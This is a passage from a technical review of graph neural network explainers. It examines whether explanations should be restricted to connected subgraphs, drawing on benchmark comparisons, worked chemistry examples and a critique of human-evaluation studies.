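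In Serra and Niepert's drawings of MUTAG₀ molecules, the connected version usually marked a complete ring with its nitro group. The unconstrained version always marked the nitro group but sometimes missed the ring. The constraint helped recover the expected motif in these examples, although the drawings don't show whether the classifier needed the ring.

### Comparisons with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

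Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers, including SubgraphX and RG-Explainer, without proposing one of their own. On their Grid dataset, a GNN has to recognise whether a random graph has a three-by-three grid attached. They used the AUC to measure how well each explanation matched the grid, and measured its faithfulness by combining tests that keep the explanation with tests that remove it. Since some explainers weight nodes and others weight edges, the team first converted every edge mask to a node mask by averaging the weights of each node's edges.

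The averages below cover the three GNNs for which all four explainers have scores. The range covers every GNN with a score.

| Explainer | Connected only | Average match | Range of match | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | no | 0.50 | 0.33–0.81 | 0.30 |
| PGExplainer | no | 0.47 | 0.30–0.94 | 0.37 |
| SubgraphX | yes | 0.72 | 0.65–0.90 | 0.55 |
| RG-Explainer | yes | 0.68 | 0.09–1.00 | 0.56 |

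Both connected-only methods do better on average. SubgraphX is fairly good for every GNN, while RG-Explainer is nearly perfect for three and far worse than chance for one. Growing an explanation from a single starting point may contribute to RG-Explainer's uneven results, because a connected explanation that starts in the wrong place can be wrong throughout.

SubgraphX had the best average rank for both match and fidelity across all four graph-classification datasets. However, the best single pairings of an explainer with a GNN used two gradient methods that don't require connected subgraphs. SubgraphX also did poorly on Stars, where the label depends on the number of star-shaped motifs in the graph. Its match scores there ranged from 0.37 to 0.53, while random masks would average 0.5.

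Longa and colleagues don't report running times, but Serra and Niepert timed each explainer on their test graphs. These times don't include training PGExplainer and L2xGNN. GradCAM is another gradient method.

| Explainer | Connected only | F1, BA-2Motifs | F1, MUTAG₀ | Seconds for 100 BA-2Motifs graphs | Seconds for 223 MUTAG₀ graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | no | 32.9 | 50.2 | 227 | 529 |
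| PGExplainer | no | 27.7 | 54.9 | 0.64 | 1.74 |
| GradCAM | no | 59.0 | 68.8 | 1.41 | 2.66 |
| SubgraphX | yes | 60.4 | 56.8 | 3,501 | 25,585 |
| L2xGNN, any edges | no | 67.1 | 66.9 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| L2xGNN, connected | yes | 63.8 | 70.7 | 0.73 | 1.08 |

SubgraphX clearly beats GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, but its lead on MUTAG₀ is small. GradCAM nearly equals SubgraphX on BA-2Motifs and beats it by 12 points on MUTAG₀, in a tiny fraction of the time. The unconstrained L2xGNN beats SubgraphX on both datasets, though L2xGNN has the advantage of training its own classifier. The size of the explanations also affects these scores. Judging from precision and recall on MUTAG₀, SubgraphX selected about 0.6 edges for each motif edge, while GNNExplainer selected about 1.6.

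SubgraphX's inventors report a larger advantage in another test, on 50 BBBP molecules. Deleting SubgraphX's explanations lowered the GNN's probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule and GNNExplainer took 16. PGExplainer needed 362 seconds of training and then 0.02 seconds per molecule, so it takes less total time than SubgraphX for five or more molecules.

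These methods differ in search and scoring as well as connectedness, so a better result can't be attributed to connectedness alone. Yuan and colleagues included a control that runs SubgraphX's tree search over connected subgraphs but scores each one by feeding it to the GNN. SubgraphX beat this control in five of six experiments. Since both methods return only connected subgraphs, that advantage must come from the Shapley score.

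Xian and colleagues provide further evidence that the constraint isn't decisive. They deleted the explanations of 20 nodes on BA-Shapes and measured how far the GNN's confidence fell. With a two-layer GCN, it fell 85 points for GISExplainer, 75 for PGExplainer, 64 for SubgraphX and 46 for GNNExplainer. Of the two methods that allow only connected subgraphs, GISExplainer caused a larger drop than PGExplainer and SubgraphX a smaller one.

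The test also favours GISExplainer because its explanations always include at least one edge at the target node, so deleting them always cuts off some of the target's messages. If the target has only one edge, deletion isolates it, whether or not the rest of the explanation is right. Longa and colleagues avoided this kind of test for node classification because the graph that remains may not contain the target.

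### What the guarantee costs

Requiring a connected subgraph can add little running time. L2xGNN's greedy rule added no measurable time on BA-2Motifs and about two milliseconds per molecule on MUTAG₀. SubgraphX took almost two minutes per molecule on the same data because it calculates Shapley values for thousands of candidates. However, the greedy rule can miss the best connected subgraph, as it did on the five-edge path. A penalty also adds little time, but it doesn't guarantee a connected subgraph.

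For a GNN that labels a single node, requiring a connected subgraph fits the way the GNN works, provided that the subgraph includes the target node. New explainers still impose this constraint, as *SliceGX* did in 2025. When a GNN labels whole graphs, the constraint can exclude the right answer, because the explainer can't return two separate causes without also returning a path between them.

A constraint also hides information that a penalty may preserve. If an explanation still has two pieces despite a penalty, that is at least weak evidence that the GNN relied on both. A connected-only explainer returns one piece whether the GNN used one region or three, so readers can't tell which. Reporting the score of the best connected subgraph alongside that of the best unrestricted subgraph of the same size could reveal the difference. On the five-edge path, these scores are 2.1 and 2.4. A small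 gap would mean that the constraint made little difference for that prediction, while a large one would indicate that the connected explanation had left something out.

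## When a correct explanation has several pieces

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows a mutagenic molecule with two nitro groups. The paper's own explainer was the only one in the comparison to mark both. An explainer that can return only one connected piece must either leave out one group or include the carbon atoms between them.

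In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, the two nitro groups are at opposite corners of a carbon ring. If the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds are the correct explanation, the options compare as follows.

| Explanation | Bonds | Missed | Superfluous | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, in two pieces | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One group | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Both groups and a path between them | 9 | 0 | 5 | 44% | 100% | 62% |

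Leaving out a group lowers F1 by the same amount however far apart the groups are, but joining them lowers it more as the distance grows. With $d$ bonds between the two nitrogen atoms, the joined explanation has an F1 of $8/(8+d)$. For groups on neighbouring corners, $d$ is 3 and F1 is 73%, so joining them scores higher than leaving one out. When the groups are one corner further apart, the two options tie at 67%. At opposite corners, leaving a group out scores higher. Scoring atoms instead of bonds reverses that last result, because the joined explanation adds only four carbon atoms to six correct atoms and its F1 rises to 75%.

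The two errors also mislead in different ways. Suppose that one nitro group is enough for the GNN to predict mutagenicity. An explanation that shows only one group preserves the prediction, but a chemist who removes that group from the molecule won't change the prediction, because the other group remains. The joined explanation shows both groups but wrongly suggests that the ring matters.

### When any one of several motifs is enough

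Huang and colleagues study this situation as a formal task. A random process plants some of $s$ motifs in each graph, and the label is

$$Y=\max\{E_1,E_2,\dots,E_s\},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the process planted motif $i$ and 0 otherwise. A single motif is therefore enough for a label of 1. All other edges are random. Their real example is MUTAG, with the nitro group and the amino group (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens) as its two motifs.

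Their theorem concerns local explainers such as PGExplainer, which decide on each node using only the graph within a few steps of it. It assumes that the motifs are further apart than this range and occur independently, and that an explanation has, on average, no more edges than the largest motif. Under these conditions, no local explainer is optimal for their modified objective once the prediction term has enough weight. An optimal explainer returns one of the motifs present.

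A local explainer fails because it can't coordinate its choices. It has to return a nitro group or an amino group whenever one is present, since either might be the molecule's only motif. If a molecule has both, the explainer returns both and uses more edges than it needs.

Huang and colleagues outline a proof that relies on the size limit, but this step fails when motifs are rare. If two motifs have six edges each and each occurs in 30% of graphs, returning every motif present takes an average of 3.6 edges per graph, which is within a limit of six. Only the objective's information term, which penalises revealing which motifs are present, then favours returning just one.

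The theorem's ideal explanation is a single motif, so the theorem does not support explanations in several pieces. But it does suggest another way for pieces to arise. If two six-edge motifs get nearly equal mask weights and the explainer keeps the top six edges, it may keep three from each, leaving two incomplete pieces that both come from real causes.

Huang and colleagues' explainer, K-FactExplainer, trains $k$ networks like PGExplainer's, plus one that takes the whole graph as input and weights the others. They tested it on BA-4motifs, a set of 1,000 synthetic graphs in which each label has two possible motifs. Their coverage score takes as many top-ranked edges as the largest motif has and computes the share of each motif's edges among them. The highest share is the score. If the motifs are the same size, top edges that make up one complete motif score 1, and top edges split evenly between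 two motifs score 0.5.

| Explainer | Coverage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
| K-FactExplainer, $k=1$ | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, $k=2$ | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, $k=3$ | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Extra networks raise coverage a lot but AUC only slightly, probably because AUC rewards edges from any motif and so doesn't penalise an explanation that is split across motifs.

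On MUTAG, the AUC rose from 0.769 with one network to 0.895 with three and 0.915 with ten. But extra networks also helped on BA-Community, a synthetic dataset with only one motif to find per node. Huang and colleagues attribute that gain to information lost in the GNN's short node vectors, and the gain disappeared when they lengthened the vectors from 20 numbers to 80. They don't report the same test for MUTAG or BA-4motifs, so the gains there may not come from handling several motifs better. RG-Explainer, which returns only connected subgraphs, scored 0.873 on MUTAG, ahead of PGExplainer's 0.843.

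### GSAT and the case against assuming connectedness

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, object to building connectedness into an explainer because several functional groups in different parts of a molecule may determine its properties. Groups also vary in size. Those that make a molecule less soluble range from a single chlorine atom to a unit with ten carbon atoms. They therefore limit how much information an explanation carries, and avoid "potentially biased constraints such as the size or the connectivity of the selected subgraphs". They don't claim that a connectivity constraint is wrong when the true motif is connected.

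Their method, GSAT, trains a classifier that also explains itself. It keeps each edge with a learned probability $p$ and charges

$$p\log\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is usually 0.7. The charge is zero when $p=0.7$ and about 0.36 when $p=1$. Edges that the classifier doesn't need therefore drift towards 0.7, while those that it needs rise towards 1 and form the explanation. If a classifier ignored the five bonds between the groups in 1,4-dinitrobenzene, raising them all to 1 would add about 1.8 to the total charge and improve nothing.

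Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on graphs with two or three houses, labeled by the number of houses. This is a harder case for connected explanations than the nitro groups, because no one can tell from a single house that there are three. In their pictures, GSAT marks the separate houses accurately, but they give no scores for this test.

They also prove that, given certain assumptions, the subgraph that determines the label is an optimal explanation under their information limit. One assumption is that the label also determines the subgraph. This is false when either a nitro group or an amino group can produce the label, so the guarantee doesn't cover one of the main cases where a correct explanation may have several pieces.

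On a mutagenicity dataset with nitro and amino groups as the correct answers, GSAT, which has no connectivity term, had an AUC of 99.6%. Yu and colleagues' method, which has a connectivity loss, came second at 91.0%. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask, another masking method, all scored between 60% and 63%. So an explainer can do very well without a connectivity term, but these results don't show that such a term does harm. Adding one to GSAT would have tested directly whether it does.

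### Connected pieces with no path between them

Some methods require each piece to be connected but allow gaps between pieces. *SAME* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of SubgraphX, which can return two separate regions only by including the unimportant nodes between them. Those nodes use up part of its size limit. SAME first grows many small connected pieces by adding neighbouring nodes. A second search then combines the best seven pieces, whether or not they touch, and scores each combination as a whole with Shapley values.

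Ye and colleagues compared SAME with SubgraphX on two measures. The first was how far the GNN's output for the predicted class fell when they deleted the explanation. The second was how well the explanation alone preserved that output, with 1 meaning no change. Higher is better on both.

| Dataset | Deleted, SubgraphX | Deleted, SAME | Kept, SubgraphX | Kept, SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.433 | 0.489 | 1.010 | 0.993 |
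| MUTAG | 0.379 | 0.702 | 1.053 | 1.095 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.262 | 0.373 | 1.008 | 1.058 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.283 | 0.393 | 1.022 | 1.039 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.493 | 0.549 | 0.906 | 0.857 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.881 |

SAME wins all six deletion tests but only three of the six tests that keep the explanation. On BA-2Motifs and BA-Shapes, where the correct motif is a single connected piece, it wins when the explanation is deleted and loses when it is kept. The shape of the explanations alone could produce this pattern, since deleting scattered nodes breaks up the rest of the graph more than deleting connected ones. The best evidence for separate pieces comes from MUTAG, where SAME wins both tests and has its largest lead in the deletion test.

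Ye and colleagues acknowledge that single-node pieces could give the best deletion scores on most of their datasets. They chose larger pieces because scattered nodes made the visualizations hard to understand. In a trial on 30 sentences from Graph-SST5, which converts sentences to graphs of words, the score fell from 0.394 with one-word pieces to 0.359 with pieces of up to five words.

Bui and colleagues' explainer, MAGE, takes another route. For any set of nodes $T$, it replaces the GNN's output $f(T)$ with the sum of the outputs for the set's connected pieces, $\zeta(T)$:

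$$f|_E(T)=\sum_{R\in\zeta(T)}f(R).$$

This avoids running the GNN on disconnected graphs, which may not have appeared in its training data. MAGE then measures the interaction between two nodes with the same four-term formula as Muschalik and colleagues, but uses $f|_E$ as the score and adds the two nodes to a set $T$ of other nodes. A weighted average over many sets $T$ gives the pair's Myerson–Taylor index. Finally, MAGE searches for up to $m$ separate groups of nodes with the strongest internal interactions. Each group must be connected, and the groups can have at most $M$ nodes in total.

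Although MAGE doesn't require a path between groups, its index can still favour one. Suppose that nodes $a$ and $b$ are each joined only to $c$, and that the GNN outputs 1 if both $a$ and $b$ are present and 0 otherwise. Node $c$ doesn't affect the GNN's output. But without $c$, MAGE treats $a$ and $b$ as two separate pieces and adds their outputs, which are both 0, so the total reaches 1 only when all three nodes are present. Each of the three pairs gets an index of 1/3, and MAGE includes $c$ in the explanation if the size limit allows it.

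The same rule helps MAGE find both groups when either one is enough. If each group alone gives an output of 1, MAGE scores the two together as 2, so adding the second group raises the score even though it can't raise the GNN's real output any further.

Bui and colleagues tested MAGE on four datasets whose graphs may contain several motifs, using adjusted mutual information to measure how well an explainer separates the motifs from each other and from the rest of the graph. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

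| Dataset | GNNExplainer | SubgraphX | SAME | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-HouseAndGrid | 0.275 | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.998 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.606 | 0.998 |
| Mutagenic | 0.228 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 1.000 |
| Benzene | 0.178 | 0.731 | 0.617 | 0.917 |

MAGE's lead is large, but its ability to return several pieces may explain only part of it. SAME can also return several pieces, yet it scores below SubgraphX on both sets of molecules. MAGE also beats SubgraphX, with an F1 of 0.858 against 0.620, on BA-2Motifs, where there is only one motif to find. Bui and colleagues also took the numbers of nodes and pieces from the correct answers. Someone explaining a new molecule wouldn't have this information, and SubgraphX can't use the number of pieces.

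MAGE's ablation covers only two datasets, each with a single motif. Requiring each group to be connected raised MAGE's F1 by 0.004 on one and 0.013 on the other. Switching from an index that ignores the graph's structure to the Myerson–Taylor index raised it by 0.149 and 0.196. Running MAGE on the Mutagenic molecules with $m=1$ and comparing the results would test separate pieces more directly.

Rankings also change from test to test. On Graph-SST2, SAME scored well above SubgraphX in Ye and colleagues' deletion test but slightly below it in Bui and colleagues' test, at 0.216 against 0.225. *GStarX* (2022), which scores nodes individually using a rule that accounts for the graph's structure, came close to SAME in Ye and colleagues' deletion test on MUTAG, but it separated the motifs no better than chance on Bui and colleagues' Mutagenic dataset.

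*Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (2025) also splits a graph's nodes into groups that form independent subgraphs, and scores each node by how the GNN's prediction changes when the node moves between groups.

### Why one piece may still be the better guess

None of this shows that an extra piece is usually a second cause. Functional groups are normally connected, as are the houses, rings and grids in the synthetic datasets, and an explainer can easily add edges unrelated to the prediction.

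Bui and colleagues' results support this reply. When a graph has two separate motifs, SubgraphX must miss one or add a path between them, but it still scored far higher than GNNExplainer on all four datasets. An unrestricted mask can make much worse errors than those caused by requiring a connected explanation. Miao and colleagues also found that PGExplainer and GraphMask chose good explanations early in training on the mutagenicity data, then got worse as the training loss kept falling. They suspect the explainers had begun to fit accidental patterns.

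Whether to distrust a second piece depends on how common second causes are. Suppose 10% of molecules have a second cause, and an explainer finds it 80% of the time but also adds a false second piece to 30% of the other molecules. Then only 23% of the second pieces it reports are real, and discarding them all would usually be right. If half of the molecules have a second cause, 73% of the reported pieces are real, and discarding them all would usually be a mistake. A connectivity penalty discourages second pieces equally in both cases, so it needs a separate check on whether the GNN uses the piece.

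### Telling a second cause from an artefact

The most direct check is to delete the pieces separately and together. For an explanation with pieces A and B, the GNN would give these outputs in four idealised cases:

| What the GNN uses | Nothing deleted | A deleted | B deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
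| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting only B can't show whether B is an artefact, because the output stays at 1 both when the GNN doesn't use B and when A is enough without it. The tester also has to delete B after deleting A. The usual deletion score is measured after removing the whole explanation at once, so it is the same for the first three cases.

Real GNNs are less clear-cut, and a large change in a GNN's score can barely change the probability. Suppose a GNN's score for mutagenicity, before conversion to a probability, is −2 without nitro groups and rises by 6 for each group. With two groups, the probability is above 0.999. Deleting one group lowers it only to 0.98, and deleting both lowers it to 0.12. The score falls by 6 with each deletion, so it shows the effect of both groups equally well.

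Deletion can also leave an unusual graph, so Bui and colleagues report a corrected deletion score alongside the ordinary one. To test a single piece, a tester could compare the effect of deleting it with the effect of deleting random connected pieces that have the same number of atoms and bonds to the rest of the molecule. If B's effect is no larger than theirs, it is probably an artefact.

Even when two pieces both belong in the explanation, the gap between them may be an artefact, because the explainer may have dropped a path that carries evidence from one to the other. To check, the tester can restore the path and see whether the GNN's score rises more than it does after restoring equally long paths elsewhere. If the score does rise more, the path belongs in the explanation.

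Running the explainer several times on the same GNN can reveal accidental pieces, which should appear in some runs and not others, depending on the random starting point. But when either A or B is enough for the prediction, some runs may return A and others B, even though the GNN uses both. A piece that appears only occasionally therefore still needs the deletion test.

Even a piece that passes every test may not be a cause in the real world. Miao and colleagues used a synthetic dataset, Spurious-Motif, in which each graph contains one of three motifs that determines its label, but the rest of the graph is also correlated with the label in the training data. An ordinary GNN classified only about 39% of test graphs correctly when that correlation was removed, compared with 33% for guessing. The GNN had evidently relied heavily on the rest of the graph, so a faithful explanation would have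 to include edges outside the motif, even though scoring against the motif counts them as errors.

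## Whether people understand connected explanations better

Yuan and colleagues restrict SubgraphX to connected subgraphs because "disconnected nodes are hard to understand", but they cite no study of readers. For the broader claim that subgraphs are easier to understand than separate nodes or edges, they cite *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey with the same first author. The survey contains no experiment supporting that claim.

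Yuan and colleagues also point out that small recurring subgraphs are the building blocks of networks in biochemistry, ecology and neurobiology. This is a reason to expect a GNN to rely on such subgraphs, but not to expect people to read them more easily. In the paper's main text, Yuan and colleagues support their claim about readers with drawings they judged themselves. SubgraphX marked whole phrases in a sentence and a complete house-shaped subgraph in a synthetic graph, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer marked some separate edges.

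Yuan and colleagues consider SubgraphX's long running time acceptable partly because, they say, its explanations are easier for people to understand. But they also warn that human evaluations may be inaccurate because nobody knows the correct explanation, so they use deletion tests instead. This is a good reason not to ask people whether an explanation is faithful, since they can't see what the GNN used, but testing whether an explanation is intelligible still requires people.

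Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, also call SubgraphX "arguably more human-intelligible" than other perturbation methods, but they credit its Shapley values, not its connected subgraphs. They also apply the term "human-intelligible" to DEGREE, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from groups of nodes, because its subgraphs include information about the graph's structure. They cite no tests with people for either claim.

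Xian and colleagues call disconnected explanations "counterintuitive and unfaithful", which is a claim about people as well as about the GNN. They argue that such explanations don't fit how molecules function or how GNNs pass messages, but both reasons concern graphs and models, not people. Their evidence for GISExplainer is its fidelity, the small size of its explanations and a set of drawings, none of which measures what a reader understood.

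One result from Xian and colleagues shows that a faithful explanation can look wrong. On Tree-Cycles, where the motif is a ring of six nodes, GISExplainer marked incomplete rings. They attribute this to the GNN's two layers, which limited the search to nodes within two steps of the target. The node opposite the target is three steps away, so at most four of the ring's six edges can carry information to the target. A complete ring would probably look better to readers, but it would include two edges that the GNN couldn't use.

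### What chemists' approval can show

Yu and colleagues used a connectivity loss to help extract fragments from molecules. They show example molecules and report that chemical experts looked at some of the fragments and confirmed that those from their method were more compact and reasonable. They don't state how many experts took part, what question the experts answered, or whether the experts knew which method had produced each fragment.

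Expert approval can help rule out fragments that make no chemical sense, but it can't show that the GNN used the approved fragments, or that a chemist who sees them can predict the GNN's output for another molecule. A few example drawings don't show how often the experts would have rejected the method's explanations.

Whether people approve of an explanation also depends on what they expect to see. Yuan and colleagues counted it as a success when SubgraphX marked the carbon rings in two mutagenic molecules, because chemists associate both carbon rings and nitro groups with mutagenicity. Luo and colleagues preferred nitro groups to carbon rings as the explanation for a similar molecule. A complete carbon ring is connected and familiar, so a viewer may accept it whether or not the GNN relied on it.

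A more systematic approach is to decide which atoms are responsible before running the explainer, then score each explanation against that answer. The mutagenicity benchmarks that treat nitro and amino groups as correct work this way. Nobody has to look at the explanation, so a tidy drawing can't influence the score, but the score also can't show whether anyone would understand the explanation. It measures agreement with chemical knowledge, and a connected explanation can score well simply because functional groups are connected.

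### A vote for paths

*PaGE-Link*, which explains a predicted link with short paths between its two ends, reports a human evaluation. The researchers trained a GNN on AugCitation, a citation network to which they had added links from authors to papers those authors would supposedly like. They picked 100 predicted links at random and drew three explanations for each, one from PaGE-Link and one each from versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer they had adapted for link prediction.

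The respondents ranged from graduate students to professors, and some had no knowledge of GNNs. They saw the structure of each explanation and the types of its nodes and edges, but not the name of the method. They chose the best explanation of why the model predicted that the author would like the paper. At least three people judged the explanations for each link. The paper reports that respondents chose PaGE-Link's explanations in 78.79% of 340 answers. No whole number of answers out of 340 gives that percentage, so the team may have left a few out of the calculation.

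The main text gives no significance test, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. Random choices among three options would give each one about 33%. Even if the 340 answers carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the result would be more than nine standard errors above 33%. A bigger concern is that the paper doesn't report the number of respondents. If nobody judged the same link twice, four people could have given all 340 answers.

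In one example from the paper, the GNN recommended a paper on planning bicycle corridors to the computer scientist Vipin Kumar. PaGE-Link's path leads from Kumar to a paper he wrote with Shashi Shekhar, then to Shekhar, and then to the recommended paper, which Shekhar also wrote. A reader can see from this path that Kumar may like the paper because his co-author wrote it. The top edges from the other two methods were often disconnected from the author, the paper or both.

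However, PaGE-Link's paths are connected and also contain both ends of the predicted link, and the survey doesn't separate the effects of these two properties. Suppose an explanation leads from the recommended paper to its field of study, then to another paper in that field, and then to that paper's author. It is connected and also has three edges, but it doesn't include Kumar, so it doesn't explain why the GNN recommended the paper to him. Readers might reject it as readily as three scattered edges. A connectivity penalty can produce such an explanation, so the preference for PaGE-Link doesn't necessarily mean that people would prefer explanations produced with that penalty.

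The explanations also differed in accuracy. When the team built AugCitation, they added a link only if a short path without high-degree nodes already joined the author and the paper. The correct explanations are therefore exactly the type of path that PaGE-Link looks for. Its masks had an AUC of 0.928 on AugCitation, compared with 0.829 for the adapted GNNExplainer and 0.586 for the adapted PGExplainer. Respondents may have preferred PaGE-Link because it found the right nodes more often.

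They may also have liked that PaGE-Link avoids nodes with many edges. For another author, Huan Liu, its paths went through fields of study such as "User profile" and avoided "Computer science". The narrower field is a better reason for a recommendation, but a path through "Computer science" would be just as connected.

The survey question was about the model, but respondents saw nothing of the model's behaviour except its prediction, so they could judge only whether an explanation gave a plausible reason for an author to like a paper. The vote is therefore good evidence that they found the paths more plausible, but weak evidence that they understood the GNN better. The paper also suggests that paths particularly suit people with little background in machine learning, but it reports only the combined answers of respondents with and without knowledge of GNNs.

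### A vote that paths lost

*KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar survey, in which PaGE-Link was one of the methods that lost. KGExplainer explains knowledge-graph embeddings, models that learn a vector for each entity and relation and use these vectors to score possible facts. These models don't pass messages along edges as GNNs do, so the survey is relevant here for what it shows about people who read explanations.

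To explain a predicted fact, KGExplainer starts at the fact's head entity. It removes each neighbour in turn, retrains the vectors on the surrounding part of the graph, and measures how much the fact's score changes. It keeps the neighbours whose removal changes the score most, then repeats this with their neighbours until it reaches the tail. The result is a connected subgraph that can include several paths from head to tail.

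The survey covered 20 predicted facts from a dataset of family relations, such as one person being another's father. For each fact, respondents chose among four explanations. Kelpie gave a set of separate facts, DRUM and PaGE-Link gave paths, and KGExplainer gave a subgraph. The respondents were students and professors, again with and without relevant knowledge. Respondents chose KGExplainer's explanation in 65 of 78 answers, or 83.3%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. As in the PaGE-Link survey, as few as four people could have given all the answers.

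DRUM and PaGE-Link also return connected explanations, so connectedness can't be why people preferred KGExplainer to them. The three losing methods received 13 votes in total, but Ma and colleagues don't report how many each received, so the survey doesn't show whether people preferred connected paths to Kelpie's separate facts.

The methods also differed in other results on the same dataset. The last column gives the share of correct predictions that the model ranked first and that stayed first when a GNN trained to imitate the model was given only the explanation. The KGExplainer figures are for a version that explains TransE, an embedding model.

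| Explainer | Connected | Average number of edges | Predictions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | not required | 8.3 | 27.6% |
| DRUM | yes | – | 16.2% |
| PaGE-Link | yes | 3.1 | 27.1% |
| KGExplainer | yes | 9.8 | 34.6% |
| Random paths | yes | – | 27.0% |

KGExplainer's explanations had about three times as many edges as PaGE-Link's, and people may have preferred them because they contained more facts. An example from Ma and colleagues supports this. A model predicts that the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com are competitors. They argue that a path showing that both invest in retail isn't enough, because the companies might operate in different places. Adding the fact that both are in China makes the prediction more convincing. The original path was already connected, so the improvement comes from the extra information.

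The preference for KGExplainer was also much stronger than its advantage in faithfulness. A large majority preferred its explanations, even though they recovered only about a third of the model's predictions, seven or eight percentage points more than those of Kelpie, PaGE-Link or random paths. This doesn't prove that people voted for unfaithful explanations, because Ma and colleagues don't report the recovery rate for the 20 facts in the survey, and the GNN that tested the explanations only imitates the original model.

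The survey would have been more useful if it had included the random paths. They join the same two entities as KGExplainer's subgraphs, but the program picks them without checking whether they affect the model. If readers had often chosen random paths over Kelpie's facts, that would suggest that a connected explanation can persuade people regardless of its content. Consistently rejecting the random paths would suggest that readers were judging the content as well.

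### When people prefer text

Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GnnXemplar*, compared drawings of subgraphs with explanations in words. Their program describes how a GNN labels the nodes of a large network. It picks nodes that are typical of each class. For each one, a large language model writes a rule as code, revises it until it agrees well enough with the GNN on a sample of nodes, and translates it into plain language. In a fraud-detection example, a rule might flag accounts that make more than ten transactions a week, average less than $100 per transaction, and transact at a different frequency from most of their neighbours.

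The 60 participants in one study preferred the text to the drawings. The comparison varied the format of the explanation but not its connectedness. The fraud rule refers to an account's neighbours but doesn't select particular edges, so it has no pieces to connect.

Armgaan and colleagues use text because a drawing of a target's neighbourhood in a large network would be almost impossible to read. The nodes within two steps of the target can number in the hundreds or thousands. This neighbourhood is always connected, so an explanation has to be small as well as connected to be readable. A penalty that connects two pieces by adding a long path between them could make the explanation harder to read.

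A gap may also be easier to understand when readers can see the rest of the graph. Yuan and colleagues draw the whole graph and mark the explanation in bold. In a drawing like this of 1,4-dinitrobenzene, readers would see the carbon ring between the two marked nitro groups and could easily tell how the groups are related. In a network with thousands of nodes, there may be no room to draw what lies between two marked edges. Disconnected explanations could therefore be hard to understand in citation networks but cause no difficulty in small molecules. None of these studies tested this by showing the same explanation with and without the rest of the graph.

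### How to test understanding

A better test of understanding is whether people can use an explanation to predict what the GNN will do. Suppose a GNN labels a molecule as mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group. Each reader sees one of three explanations for 1,4-dinitrobenzene and predicts whether each of four edits will change the label. Suppose also that readers think the GNN needs everything in the explanation and ignores everything else.

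| Edit | Label changes? | Prediction from one group | Prediction from two separate groups | Prediction from both groups and a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first group | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Remove the second group | no | no | yes | yes |
| Remove both groups | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Replace a ring atom on the path | no | no | no | yes |
| Correct predictions | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

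Readers predict correctly most often from the explanation with one group, even though it leaves out half of the evidence. They predict correctly least often from the one with both groups and a path, because they wrongly conclude that both groups and the ring are necessary.

When the explanation shows two separate groups, readers get all four predictions right if they assume that either group is enough, but only two if they assume that the GNN needs both. The connected explanation has only one piece, so readers don't have to make this choice. A caption stating which assumption is right would also remove the ambiguity, and it might help readers more than a path between the groups.

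These predictions are based on assumptions about how readers reason, and real readers may reason differently. A limited search found no study that tested people on this kind of task with both connected and disconnected GNN explanations, and none that varied connectedness alone.

A study of whether people understand connected explanations better would need to keep the GNN, the prediction, and the explanation's size and faithfulness the same. For each prediction, researchers could look for two sets of edges, one connected and one not, that are the same size and lower the GNN's output equally when deleted. Such pairs may be rare, but the study could use only predictions that have them. Each participant should see only one explanation of a given prediction, because a disconnected explanation may look worse next to a path than it does alone. In the surveys for PaGE-Link and KGExplainer, people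 compared the explanations directly.

The study would also have to be larger than Ma and colleagues' survey. If readers made correct predictions 60% of the time with disconnected explanations and 70% with connected ones, detecting the difference with a probability of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 360 independent answers for each type of explanation. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so the number needed would be higher. Ma and colleagues had 78 answers in total, which is enough to detect a lopsided preference but not a moderate improvement in understanding.

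Researchers could show a third group of readers random connected subgraphs of the same size, and ask all the readers how confident they are. If readers were more confident with a random connected subgraph than with a faithful disconnected one, but predicted the GNN's behaviour less accurately, the connected shape would be misleading them.
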